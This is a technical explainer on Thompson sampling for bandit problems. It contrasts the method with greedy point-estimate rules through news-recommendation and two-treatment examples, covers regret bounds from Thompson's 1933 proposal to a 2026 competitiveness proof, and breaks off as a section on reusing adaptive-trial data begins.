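# Thompson sampling in contextual bandits, compared with acting on a maximum-likelihood fit

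## Repeated choices where only the chosen action's outcome is seen

In a contextual bandit problem, a decision-maker faces the same kind of choice repeatedly. In each round, they see some information, pick one of several actions, and learn only that action's outcome. A doctor choosing between treatments faces this kind of problem, as does a website choosing an advertisement. The name comes from slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, each paying out at its own unknown rate, who can learn about a lever only by pulling it. "Contextual" refers to the information that arrives before each choice.

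Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, is a rule for choosing actions when only the chosen action's outcome is seen. It keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about how actions affect outcomes, draws one hypothesis from it at random, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The more familiar approach is to fit a model to the data so far, usually by maximum likelihood, and act as though the fitted model were true. Both rules can use the same model and data, and they differ only in whether they act on a random draw or on the fitted model. The effect of this difference depends a good deal on the problem.

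### A news site and its visitors

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treat the choice of a story for each visitor to a news page as a contextual bandit. Round $t$ runs like this:

1. A visitor arrives, and the site observes a context $x_t$: features of the visitor, such as age and location, and sometimes features of the articles too.
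2. The site picks an action $a_t$, or arm, which here means one article from the current pool.
3. The site observes a reward $r_t$, equal to 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

The triple $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$ joins the record, and the next choice may use everything in it. Since the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward of showing an article to a given visitor is the probability of a click. The setting also requires that contexts do not depend on earlier actions or outcomes, a condition that Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. For example, showing a sports story to one visitor does not change who arrives next. Problems where actions do affect later contexts, such as controlling a robot whose movements change its position, belong to the wider field of reinforcement learning.

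The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always taking the truly best action. Li and colleagues define it over $T$ rounds as

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_{t,a_t^*}-r_{t,a_t}\bigr].$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the action with the highest true expected reward in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the site took. If the best article for a visitor has a 5% chance of a click and the site shows one with a 3% chance, the round adds 0.02 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicks. This benchmark is demanding because the best article can differ from visitor to visitor. As Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an article may be excellent for some visitors and terrible for others, so the site must learn a policy, which maps contexts to actions, rather than find a single popular article. The site's operators cannot calculate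 their own regret because they do not know the true click probabilities, so regret is used to evaluate algorithms in proofs and simulations.

Fixed-parameter regret is the regret on one particular problem, and a general guarantee on it must hold for every problem in some class. Bayesian regret is the average regret over problems drawn from a prior distribution. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) notes that a guarantee for fixed-parameter regret implies one for Bayesian regret, but the converse generally fails. The average can be low even when regret is very high on a few problems.

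### The rewards that stay hidden

Most machine learning is supervised, meaning that a programmer has examples with correct labels and fits a model to predict those labels. If an image of a handwritten digit is labelled 7, for example, the programmer can check the program's guess against the label, and could have checked any other guess the same way.

A click doesn't show how the visitor would have responded to the alternatives. Suppose the site shows a visitor an article on pensions and the visitor ignores it. The site learns something about that visitor's interest in pensions, but not whether they would have clicked on the football results. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) uses the common name for this problem, "the absence of counterfactual".

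The data can be pictured as a grid with one row for each visitor and one column for each article. A supervised learner would have the whole grid. With 20 articles and a million visitors, the site has only one entry per row, or a million out of 20 million. These entries are not a representative sample, because the site's own earlier choices decided which ones it saw. Zhang and colleagues base their method on this grid and attribute the decision-maker's uncertainty to the empty cells, because if every cell were full, one could fit a good policy to the complete table without exploring further.

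In some repeated decisions, the outcomes of the actions not chosen are also visible. Slivkins mentions an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning and by evening can see how all the other stocks moved. That investor has no reason to buy a stock merely to find out about it. The news site does have such a reason, so its choices serve both to earn reward now and to gain information, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) stress in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best now, while exploration means taking another action to learn about it, which usually reduces the reward in the current round.

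### From a reward model to a posterior

Visitors differ, so the site needs a reward model to apply what it learns from one visitor to the next. The model, written $P(r \mid x, a, \theta)$, gives the probability of reward $r$ when the context is $x$, the action is $a$ and the model's parameters are $\theta$. For news clicks, Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, use a $\theta$ that contains, for each article, one weight per visitor feature. They multiply each of the visitor's features by its weight, add the results, and pass the total through a logistic curve to get a click probability between 0 and 1.

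Write $D$ for the record of past triples $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$. The likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_i P(r_i \mid x_i, a_i, \theta),$$

the probability of the observed rewards under given parameters, read as a function of the parameters. The data stay fixed and $\theta$ varies. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value at the top of this function:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ML}}=\arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log P(r_i \mid x_i, a_i, \theta).$$

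The maximum-likelihood estimate is the parameter setting under which the observed clicks and non-clicks were most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. For one article and no visitor features, the estimate is clicks divided by showings. It can be unreliable when there are few showings. If the site has shown an article once and the visitor clicked, the estimate is 100%. For an article with no showings, the likelihood is flat because every click probability fits the empty record equally well.

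Bayesian statistics replaces the single best value with a distribution. It starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D)=\frac{P(\theta)\prod_i P(r_i \mid x_i, a_i, \theta)}{\int P(\theta')\prod_i P(r_i \mid x_i, a_i, \theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

Each parameter setting starts with its prior weight, which then rises or falls according to how probable the setting made each observed reward. The denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the weights to add up to one. The posterior is narrower where there are more data. The maximum-likelihood estimate is a single parameter setting, so it doesn't show how wide the posterior is.

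This formula has no term for how the site chose which articles to show. Slivkins proves that none is necessary, provided the update uses the whole record. The probability of each choice depended on the earlier record and not on $\theta$, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

Between the two approaches lies the maximum a posteriori estimate, the highest point of the posterior:

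$$\hat\theta_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_\theta \left[\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid x_i, a_i, \theta)+\log P(\theta)\right].$$

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation adds a term to the maximum-likelihood criterion that penalises parameter values with low prior probability. Engineers know it as penalised or regularised fitting. Blundell and colleagues note that a Gaussian prior on the weights amounts to a penalty on their squares (L2 regularisation), and a Laplace prior to a penalty on their absolute sizes (L1). Anyone who fits a click model with a weight penalty is therefore implicitly using a prior.

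### Three ways to act on the same record

Russo and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Adapted to the news site, it has three articles, no visitor features, and click rates far higher than any real news page would get. The prior is uniform, so every click probability from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible.

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
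| Clicks | 600 | 400 | 2 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Posterior mean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Chance that its posterior draw is the highest | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Acting on the maximum-likelihood estimate means showing article 1, and so does acting on the posterior mean. Averaging over the posterior raises article 3's estimate from 0.40 to 0.43, far too little to change the choice. Acting on one posterior draw means sampling a click probability for each article from its posterior and showing the article with the highest sampled value. This shows article 1 about 82% of the time and article 3 about 18%.

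Rules that act on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the posterior mean or the maximum a posteriori estimate are all greedy. They always take the action that is best under a point estimate and never explore on purpose. Even with an ideal prior and an exact posterior, a site acting on the posterior mean would still show article 1 to the next visitor and very probably to the thousand after that. The important difference here is between acting on a point estimate and acting on a random draw from the posterior. This is separate from the debate between frequentist and Bayesian statistics, since a Bayesian can do either.

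In more complicated models, acting on the posterior mean can mean two things. Chapelle and Li average the expected reward over the whole posterior, while Russo and colleagues average the parameters and then plug that average into the model. Both methods are greedy, and they agree when expected reward is linear in the parameters but can differ slightly when it is not, as with a logistic curve.

Given the prior, no choice has a higher expected reward in the current round than the greedy one, so it is the right choice if only one visitor remains. At this point in the example, Thompson sampling gives up about three clicks per hundred visitors, but it gathers information about article 3, which has roughly a one-in-five chance of being the best article. A greedy rule will probably never collect this information and can keep choosing a worse action indefinitely.

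An epsilon-greedy rule explicitly adds exploration to a point estimate. In each round, it picks one of the $K$ actions uniformly at random with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the greedy action. The greedy action is therefore chosen with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$, and each other action with probability $\varepsilon/K$. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses this formula with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

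An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and takes the action with the largest total. In the version Slivkins describes, the margin is $\sqrt{2\log(T)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the rule has taken the action so far. The margin is therefore large for actions with few trials and shrinks as the rule takes them more often.

Thompson sampling doesn't set aside a share of choices for exploration or add a bonus for uncertainty, so its trade-off between exploring and exploiting has to come from the random draw from the posterior. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) observes that this makes the trade-off harder to see than in rules like epsilon-greedy, where it is part of the design.

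### The loop, and why it matches probabilities

In the general form that Chapelle and Li give, Thompson sampling repeats these steps:

1. Receive the context $x_t$.
2. Draw one parameter setting $\theta_t$ from the posterior $P(\theta \mid D)$.
3. Take the action $a_t$ with the highest expected reward under the draw, $\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t, a, \theta_t]$.
4. Observe the reward $r_t$.
5. Add $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$ to $D$, update the posterior, and return to the first step.

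Replace the draw in step 2 with a point estimate and the loop becomes a greedy rule. Everything else can stay as it is.

The draw gives the rule a neat property. In any round, the probability that Thompson sampling takes an action equals the posterior probability that this action is the best one:

$$\Pr(a_t=a \mid x_t, D)=\int \mathbb{1}\!\left[\mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t,a,\theta]=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t,a',\theta]\right]P(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

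The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, so the integral adds up the posterior weight of all the parameter settings under which $a$ is best for this visitor. Each article has a region of parameter space containing every setting that makes it the best choice. (Settings that produce exact ties lie on the borders between regions and have zero posterior probability when the posterior is smooth.) The probability that article 3 is best is the share of the posterior in its region. A random draw from the posterior falls in that region with the same probability, and when it does, the rule shows article 3, so the two sides of the equation are equal. Slivkins proves the equivalence in two lines. Statisticians call this behaviour probability matching.

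The best action under a given posterior draw depends on the context. Under a single draw, football may rank first for a teenager and pensions first for a sixty-year-old, so the choice probabilities differ between visitors even though the posterior is the same.

Thompson sampling can therefore choose an action without evaluating the integral. Computing the probability that each article is best would be infeasible for a model with thousands of weights, but the rule only has to choose each article with that probability, and it does so by acting on a single draw of the weights from the posterior. The integral is still needed when the choice probabilities themselves must be known. For example, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* gives every action a minimum probability of 0.01, and imposing such a floor requires knowing which probabilities fall below it.

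*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) acknowledges that matching is suboptimal when the probabilities are known, but points out that in Thompson sampling they are unknown. Suppose a coin is known to land heads 70% of the time. Someone who always calls heads is right in 70% of tosses, while someone who calls heads in a random 70% of tosses and tails in the rest is right in only 58%. Unlike the person calling the coin, the site can still learn from the outcomes, because article 3's 18% share is based on only five showings. If the next five visitors who see the article ignore it, its share drops below 1%; if all five click, its share climbs to about 70%. Article 2 gets practically no showings, because a thousand trials have already shown that it is almost certainly not the best. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would keep giving articles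 2 and 3 the same 3.3% each for as long as article 1 led.

### A draw of the click probability, not of a click

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of step 2. The draw is a plausible value of the parameters, such as a click probability of 0.55, not a simulated outcome, such as a click. Sampling outcomes instead would make the algorithm behave quite differently.

Suppose the site used the posterior means in the table to simulate one click or non-click for each of the three articles, then showed an article with the highest result, breaking ties at random. It would show article 2 in about 27% of rounds, even after a thousand trials that all but rule it out. More data would not help, because a visitor's decision to click remains a matter of chance even when the site knows the click probability exactly. Exploration that comes from uncertainty about a parameter, by contrast, shrinks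 as data accumulate and that uncertainty falls.

Current methods differ in whether the values they draw include reward noise. *Ballad* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among language models that search for new heuristics. It models each reward as a noisy value around an unknown mean, and in each round it draws one mean per model and picks the model with the largest. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) draws a reward for each action from the predictive distribution, which includes noise as well as uncertainty about the parameters, so its rule differs from the loop above.

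## Two medical treatments and the rule Thompson proposed in 1933

In 1933 William R. Thompson, of Yale's pathology department, published a paper in the statistics journal *Biometrika* on how to calculate, from a sample of each, the chance that one unknown probability is larger than another. The practical problem behind it was how a doctor should choose between two treatments with only a handful of results for each. Statisticians rightly distrust conclusions from small samples, but the next patient needs treatment before the sample gets large. Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide a decision that must be made before more data can arrive.

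Call the treatments A and B, and let $P$ be the probability, given the results so far, that A is the better one. Thompson proposed that the fraction of new patients who receive A should be some increasing function of $P$, with the rest receiving B, until more evidence is available. Alternatively, a doctor could pick each patient's treatment at random with those probabilities. The simplest such function is $P$ itself, which gives the rule now called Thompson sampling. Under this rule, if A is 70% likely to be better, 70% of the next patients get A.

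A trial that splits its patients equally until the end keeps giving half of them the worse treatment long after the results have begun to favour the other one. Switching everyone to whichever treatment is ahead avoids this, but it bases the treatment of all later patients on very little data. Thompson's scheme lies between the two. He claimed only that it would spare a considerable number of people the inferior treatment, not that it was the best possible scheme.

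Thompson extended the idea to more than two treatments in 1935. When the statistician Herbert Robbins set out the two-armed bandit problem in 1952, he was apparently unaware of Thompson's work. Researchers rediscovered the rule independently several times, as Russo and colleagues recount, but it received little attention until about 2010, when two papers, one of them by Chapelle and Li, showed that it performed well in experiments. One suggested reason for the neglect is that Thompson sampling lacked the strong theoretical guarantees of upper-confidence-bound rules. The best results established only that its average regret per round eventually goes to zero.

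### One failure and one cure

Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, but the doctors don't know this. They have no information that distinguishes one patient from another, so there is no context, only an action (A or B) and a reward (1 for a cure, 0 for a failure). They try each treatment once, and A fails while B succeeds. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

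The maximum-likelihood estimate, cures divided by patients treated, is 0 for A and 1 for B. A doctor who acts greedily on these estimates gives B to the third patient and to every patient after that. B's estimate will fall from 1 towards 0.5 as failures come in, and a bad run could take it lower, but it can never reach 0 because the first cure stays in the count. A's estimate stays at 0 because nobody receives A any more.

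Giving a patient B instead of A lowers the expected number of cures by 0.1, so a trial that opens this way loses about 1,000 cures over 10,000 patients. This opening has probability 0.20, so it adds about 200 cures to the average loss. Both treatments may also fail at first, again with probability 0.20. Both estimates are then 0, and a greedy doctor who breaks ties with a coin flip will settle permanently on whichever treatment cures a patient first. That treatment is B with probability 5/11, which raises the average loss to about 290 cures.

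More data does not correct the mistake, because all the new data are about B. The doctor ends up with a precise estimate of B's cure rate and an estimate of A's based on one person.

### The Beta distribution as a tally

For a reward of 0 or 1, the posterior takes a very convenient form. A treatment with cure rate $\theta$ that has produced $s$ cures and $f$ failures has likelihood $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$. Multiplying by a uniform prior changes nothing except the scale, and the result is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. In general, the density of a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution is proportional to

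$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The uniform prior is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$. After treating a patient and seeing the reward $r$, the doctor updates the treatment used by

$$(\alpha,\beta)\leftarrow(\alpha+r,\ \beta+1-r),$$

and leaves the other treatment's parameters alone. A cure adds one to $\alpha$ and a failure adds one to $\beta$, so the whole of Bayes' rule amounts to keeping two tallies for each treatment.

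After the opening above, A has the posterior $\text{Beta}(1,2)$, with density $2(1-\theta)$, and B has $\text{Beta}(2,1)$, with density $2\theta$. A's distribution leans towards low cure rates and B's towards high ones, but both still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. One result per treatment rules out almost nothing. The probability that a draw for A exceeds a draw for B is

$$P=\int_0^1 \underbrace{a^2}_{\Pr(\theta_B<a)}\cdot\, 2(1-a)\,da=2\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac16.$$

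Thompson sampling therefore gives A to the third patient with probability 1/6, where the greedy rule gives it with probability 0.

Much of Thompson's paper concerns how to calculate this number for longer records. With uniform priors, and with $s_A, f_A, s_B, f_B$ for the cures and failures under each treatment, it comes to a finite sum:

$$P=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j=0}^{s_A}\binom{s_A+s_B-j}{s_B}\binom{f_A+f_B+1+j}{f_B}}{\displaystyle\binom{s_A+f_A+s_B+f_B+2}{s_B+f_B+1}}.$$

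For the opening in the example, the sum has a single term and again gives 1/6. A modern program can skip the formula and compare one draw from each Beta distribution.

### A prior alone does not free the greedy rule

A uniform prior replaces the absurd estimate of 0% after a single failure with a posterior mean of 1/3 for A. The doctor can still get locked into one treatment by always giving the one with the higher posterior mean.

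B starts at 2/3. It loses its lead only if its posterior mean sinks to 1/3, and that takes at least three more failures than twice the number of further cures. Since B really cures half its patients, such a run has to come early or it will probably never come at all. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the count of failures minus twice the cures ever rises by one from its present level. Either the next patient is a failure, which is enough, or the next patient is a cure, which puts the count two lower and leaves it three steps to climb. Hence

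$$\rho=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho^3,$$

and the solution below 1 is $\rho=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$. Three steps have probability $\rho^3\approx0.24$. At that point the two means are equal, and if a coin decides ties, the overall chance that the doctor ever gives A again is about 0.20.

| After A fails and B succeeds | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values compared (A, B) | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | one draw from each posterior |
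| Chance that the next patient gets A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Chance of never giving A again | 1 | about 0.80 | 0 |
| Average loss from permanent lock-in, over 10,000 patients | 200 | about 160 | none |

The last row multiplies the loss by the 0.20 chance of the opening. Moving from maximum likelihood to a Bayesian estimate saves about 40 of the 200 cures, though the true saving is smaller because A may fail again when it is next tried. Most of the loss remains as long as the doctor acts on a point estimate. The entry for Thompson sampling is zero because it cannot permanently abandon A after a single failure, though it still loses some cures by continuing to give B to some patients.

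Russo and colleagues find the same thing in a simulation with three actions whose success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They give every action a uniform prior and run each rule 10,000 times for 1,000 rounds. Their greedy rule acts on the posterior mean, and it often gets stuck. If it starts with the 0.7 action and succeeds twice, that action's mean rises to 0.75 while the untried actions stay at 0.5. The rule then tends to keep choosing that action, because the estimate converges to 0.7, which is still above 0.5. The same arithmetic as for B shows that at least a third of the runs stick permanently with the inferior action they tried first. Thompson sampling chose the best action in the last round in an overwhelming majority of runs. Its regret per round approached zero over time, whereas the greedy rule's did not.

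### How long A has to wait

In the trial where A has failed once, B's success rate settles near 50% as more patients receive it, and its draws cluster around 0.5. A's posterior is still $\text{Beta}(1,2)$, so a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability $(1-0.5)^2=1/4$. Each new patient therefore has about a 1/4 chance of receiving A until a doctor tries it again. On average, about three patients receive B before that happens.

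The second trial of A may fail as well. A's posterior is then $\text{Beta}(1,3)$, and the chance that the next patient receives A falls to 1/8. After $j$ failures and no cures, that chance is $(1/2)^{j+1}$, so every extra failure roughly doubles the wait for another trial of A. Unlike in the greedy lock-in, the average wait for A's first cure is finite, because A really cures 60% of patients and each extra failure has a probability of only 0.4. Each further failure therefore adds about 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as much to the average wait as the one before. With B's draws held at exactly 0.5, about 18 patients receive B, on average, before A achieves its first cure. Giving these patients B instead of A loses fewer than two expected cures.

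If A cured only 40% of patients, an extra failure would have probability 0.6, the factor would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the average wait would grow without limit. The factor is below 1 exactly when A is the better treatment. The same mechanism therefore brings a good treatment back after bad luck and lets a bad one drop out of use, without the doctor having to specify which case applies.

These waiting times are also at the centre of the first proof that Thompson sampling learns quickly, by Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. For upper-confidence-bound rules the argument is easier, because an action with few trials has a large margin added to its estimate. Once B has a long record, the rule seldom picks it, however few trials A has had. Thompson sampling gives no such assurance. In the example it goes on choosing B three times in four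 until somebody tries A again, however long B's record gets, so the proof has to show that such waits are short on average. Agrawal and Goyal treat each wait as a series of independent attempts, with an expected length of

$$\frac{1}{\Pr(\theta_A>\mu_B)}-1,$$

where $\theta_A$ is a draw from A's current posterior and $\mu_B$ is B's true cure rate. With a probability of 1/4, this is the average of three patients.

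### Exploration that fades by itself

As the tallies grow, the Beta distributions narrow, and the draws for A and B overlap less. If each treatment's record matches its true rate, B's draw is higher 33% of the time after 10 patients on each treatment, 8% of the time after 100 on each, and about three times in a million after 1,000 on each. Experimentation therefore tapers off without anyone having to choose a date to end it.

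Thompson sampling would never give B to 1,000 of the first 2,000 patients, of course. A pulls ahead and B's record grows slowly, so the posterior for B stays wide for longer than the one for A. How slowly B's record grows depends on how hard it is to mistake a 50% treatment for a 60% one. Statisticians measure that with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two success rates $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

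If a treatment has a true success rate of $q$, the chance that $n$ patients show a success rate of about $p$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\,d(p,q)}$. Similarly, after $n$ patients on B with a 50% success rate, the chance that a draw from B's posterior exceeds 0.6 shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\,d(0.5,0.6)}$. About $e^{n\,d(0.5,0.6)}$ patients therefore pass before B is tried again, so after $T$ patients in all, about $\ln T/d(0.5,0.6)$ of them have received B. This is a sketch and not a proof, but it correctly predicts that the number of patients on the worse treatment grows with the logarithm of the size of the trial.

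### The least regret a learning rule can have

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved that no reasonable rule can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. "Reasonable" needs a definition, because a doctor who always prescribes A has no regret at all in this example. That doctor would do terribly if B were the better treatment. Lai and Robbins considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the true success rates are. For all such rules,

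$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T}\ \ge\ \sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true success rate of action $i$ and $\mu^*$ is the highest of these rates. Each inferior action contributes its cost per use, $\mu^*-\mu_i$, times the number of trials needed to rule it out.

The reason is that B might actually cure slightly more than 60% of patients. If it did, a rule that stopped using B after 50% of the first $n$ patients given it were cured would lose something on nearly every later patient, so its total loss would be proportional to $T$. The probability of such a misleading record is about $e^{-n\,d(0.5,0.6)}$. To keep that probability near $1/T$, the rule has to give B to at least $\ln T/d(0.5,0.6)$ patients, even when B is the worse treatment.

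Here $d(0.5,0.6)$ is about 0.0204, so the coefficient is 0.1/0.0204, or about 4.9. With 10,000 patients, the logarithm is 9.2 and the formula gives roughly 450 patients on B and 45 lost cures. With a million patients, it gives 68 lost cures. The greedy rule's 200 lost cures grow in proportion to the number of patients, reaching 20,000 at a million. These figures show only the scale, since the theorem concerns the limit as $T$ grows and does not imply that a good rule loses at least 45 cures in a trial of 10,000.

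### From a logarithm to the right constant

The 2011 proof by Agrawal and Goyal gave the first logarithmic guarantee for Thompson sampling. For two actions whose success rates differ by $\Delta$, they bound its regret by

$$R(T)=O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\Delta^3}\right).$$

The result describes growth, and its constants are large. The proof allows the worse action $24\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials before it starts counting the waits. With $\Delta=0.1$ and 10,000 patients, that is about 22,000 trials, more than there are patients. The bound is therefore uninformative for a trial of this size, although it does rule out the greedy rule's kind of failure as $T$ increases. The guarantee also covers rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. If a patient's outcome scores 0.7, the algorithm tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and records heads as a cure. On average, the recorded cures match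 the scores, so the Beta tallies still work.

Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos closed the gap to the lower bound in 2012 for rewards of 0 or 1. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, credit them with the result and reach it by a different route. For $N$ actions and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$R(T)\le(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}\ln T+O\!\left(\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

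Since $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the coefficient of the logarithm matches the one in Lai and Robbins's bound. In the long run, no rule that learns on every problem can achieve a smaller coefficient.

The main step of this proof compares the probabilities of choosing A and B in the same round. Suppose A is the best action, and let $p$ be the probability that A's draw exceeds some threshold between the two true rates. As long as B's average and its draw are both below their thresholds, which is nearly always true once B has been tried enough times, the probability of choosing B is at most $(1-p)/p$ times the probability of choosing A. With $p=1/4$, that ratio is 3. As A accumulates trials, $p$ approaches 1 and the ratio falls exponentially fast, so B is chosen less often the more A has been chosen.

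A logarithmic bound can still be nearly useless if two treatments are very similar. Suppose A cures 60% and B cures 59.9%. The coefficient is then about 480, and the formula comes to more than 4,400 lost cures over 10,000 patients. Giving B to every single one of them would lose only 10. A second theorem in the same paper handles such cases with a bound that does not depend on the success rates:

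$$R(T)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{NT\ln T}\right).$$

If the difference is tiny, each mistake does little harm, and if it is large, the rule soon finds the better action. The hardest problems are in between, at a difference of roughly three percentage points for two treatments and 10,000 patients. No rule can guarantee regret below a constant times $\sqrt{NT}$ on all problems, so Thompson sampling's guarantee is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible. Chapelle and Li had posed such a bound as an open problem earlier that year.

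All these theorems concern fixed-parameter regret. The algorithm uses a uniform prior in its calculations, but the guarantees don't require the true cure rates to be drawn from it. They hold for a treatment with a fixed cure rate of 60%, for example.

### At most twice the mistakes of any rule

Regret compares a rule with someone who knows the best treatment from the start, so some regret is unavoidable for anyone who has to learn. A fairer comparison would be with the best rule available to a doctor who starts with the same prior. Thompson had conceded that his scheme might not be the best possible. In *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, Guha and Munagala (2014) considered the expected number of rounds in which a rule takes an action other than the best one. They conjectured that this number is never more than twice as large for Thompson sampling as for the rule that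 minimizes it, and they proved this for two actions.

In July 2026, Sellke and Valiant published a proof for any number of actions in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*. They credit the proof to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Their theorem assumes that the actions are independent under the prior, so a result for one carries no information about another, and that an action's condition changes only when someone takes that action. It holds for any number of rounds, and also when earlier mistakes count more than later ones.

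In the proof, $\Pi$ is the current posterior and $q_i$ is the probability under it that action $i$ is best. The term $L^\star_n(\Pi)$ is the smallest expected number of mistakes that any rule can achieve in the next $n$ rounds, and $L^{\text{TS}}_n(\Pi)$ is the expected number that Thompson sampling makes. The symbol $\mathsf U_i$ in front of either term means that the decision-maker sees one extra outcome of action $i$ before those rounds begin.

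Thompson sampling takes action $i$ with probability $q_i$, and that action is the best one with the same probability $q_i$. Its chance of being right in the next round is therefore $\sum_i q_i^2$, and its expected mistakes over $n+1$ rounds are

$$L^{\text{TS}}_{n+1}(\Pi)=1-\sum_i q_i^2+\sum_i q_i\,(\mathsf U_iL^{\text{TS}}_n)(\Pi).$$

The one-step inequality that Sellke and Valiant prove has nearly the same form, except that it is about the best possible rule and contains a factor of one half:

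$$L^{\star}_{n+1}(\Pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\sum_i q_i^2}{2}+\sum_i q_i\,(\mathsf U_iL^{\star}_n)(\Pi).$$

The theorem follows by induction. With no rounds left, neither rule makes any mistakes. Suppose that, for every posterior, Thompson sampling makes at most twice the minimum number of mistakes over $n$ rounds. Then each term $\mathsf U_iL^{\text{TS}}_n$ is at most $2\,\mathsf U_iL^\star_n$. Substituting this bound into the equation for Thompson sampling shows that $L^{\text{TS}}_{n+1}$ is at most twice the right-hand side of the inequality, and so at most $2L^\star_{n+1}$.

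To prove the inequality, Sellke and Valiant suppose that the best rule would begin with action $a$ and imagine a decision-maker who has a free result for some other action $i$. The decision-maker sets that result aside, takes $a$ first, and then copies the best rule, using the stored result when the rule first calls for $i$. The decision-maker's choices match the best rule's except for one added use of $a$ and one omitted choice. To show that the omitted choice is a mistake often enough for the inequality to hold, Sellke and Valiant draw two complete sets of outcomes from the posterior and swap the outcomes of every action that the rule has not yet tried. The actions are independent and nobody has observed anything about the untried ones, so the swap doesn't change any probabilities. It pairs the cases that would break the inequality with equally probable cases in which the omitted choice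 is a mistake.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced, as an example with one remaining patient shows. Suppose A is the better treatment with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$. The best rule gives A and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Thompson sampling is wrong if it picks B when A is better or A when B is better, which has total probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. This is $2(1-\varepsilon)$ times the best rule's error probability, and the ratio approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the trial that opened with A's failure and B's success, A is better with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, so Thompson sampling is wrong on the third patient with probability 10/36, compared with 6/36 for the greedy choice.

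With a uniform prior on each cure rate, a greedy rule can do best in the current round and still do far worse than the best rule over a long trial. It sticks with the worse treatment in a fixed share of trials, so its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of patients. The best rule's expected mistakes grow more slowly, so no constant factor bounds the ratio between them. The theorem's factor of 2 for Thompson sampling holds on average over the prior, but not necessarily for a particular pair of cure rates, such as 60% and 50%. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, whether the better treatment would have cured 10% more patients or 0.1% more. It does not extend to actions that share information, such as doses of the same drug, where a result for one dose changes what the doctor should believe about the others.

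## The data left by a trial that chose its own treatments

People usually reuse the records of a trial of treatments A and B after it ends. Another hospital may want to know each treatment's cure rate, or a regulator may want to know whether the difference between the two could be due to chance. The usual formulas for answering these questions assume that no patient's treatment depended on earlier patients' results. Thompson sampling and the greedy rule both violate this assumption because they use earlier results to choose each treatment.

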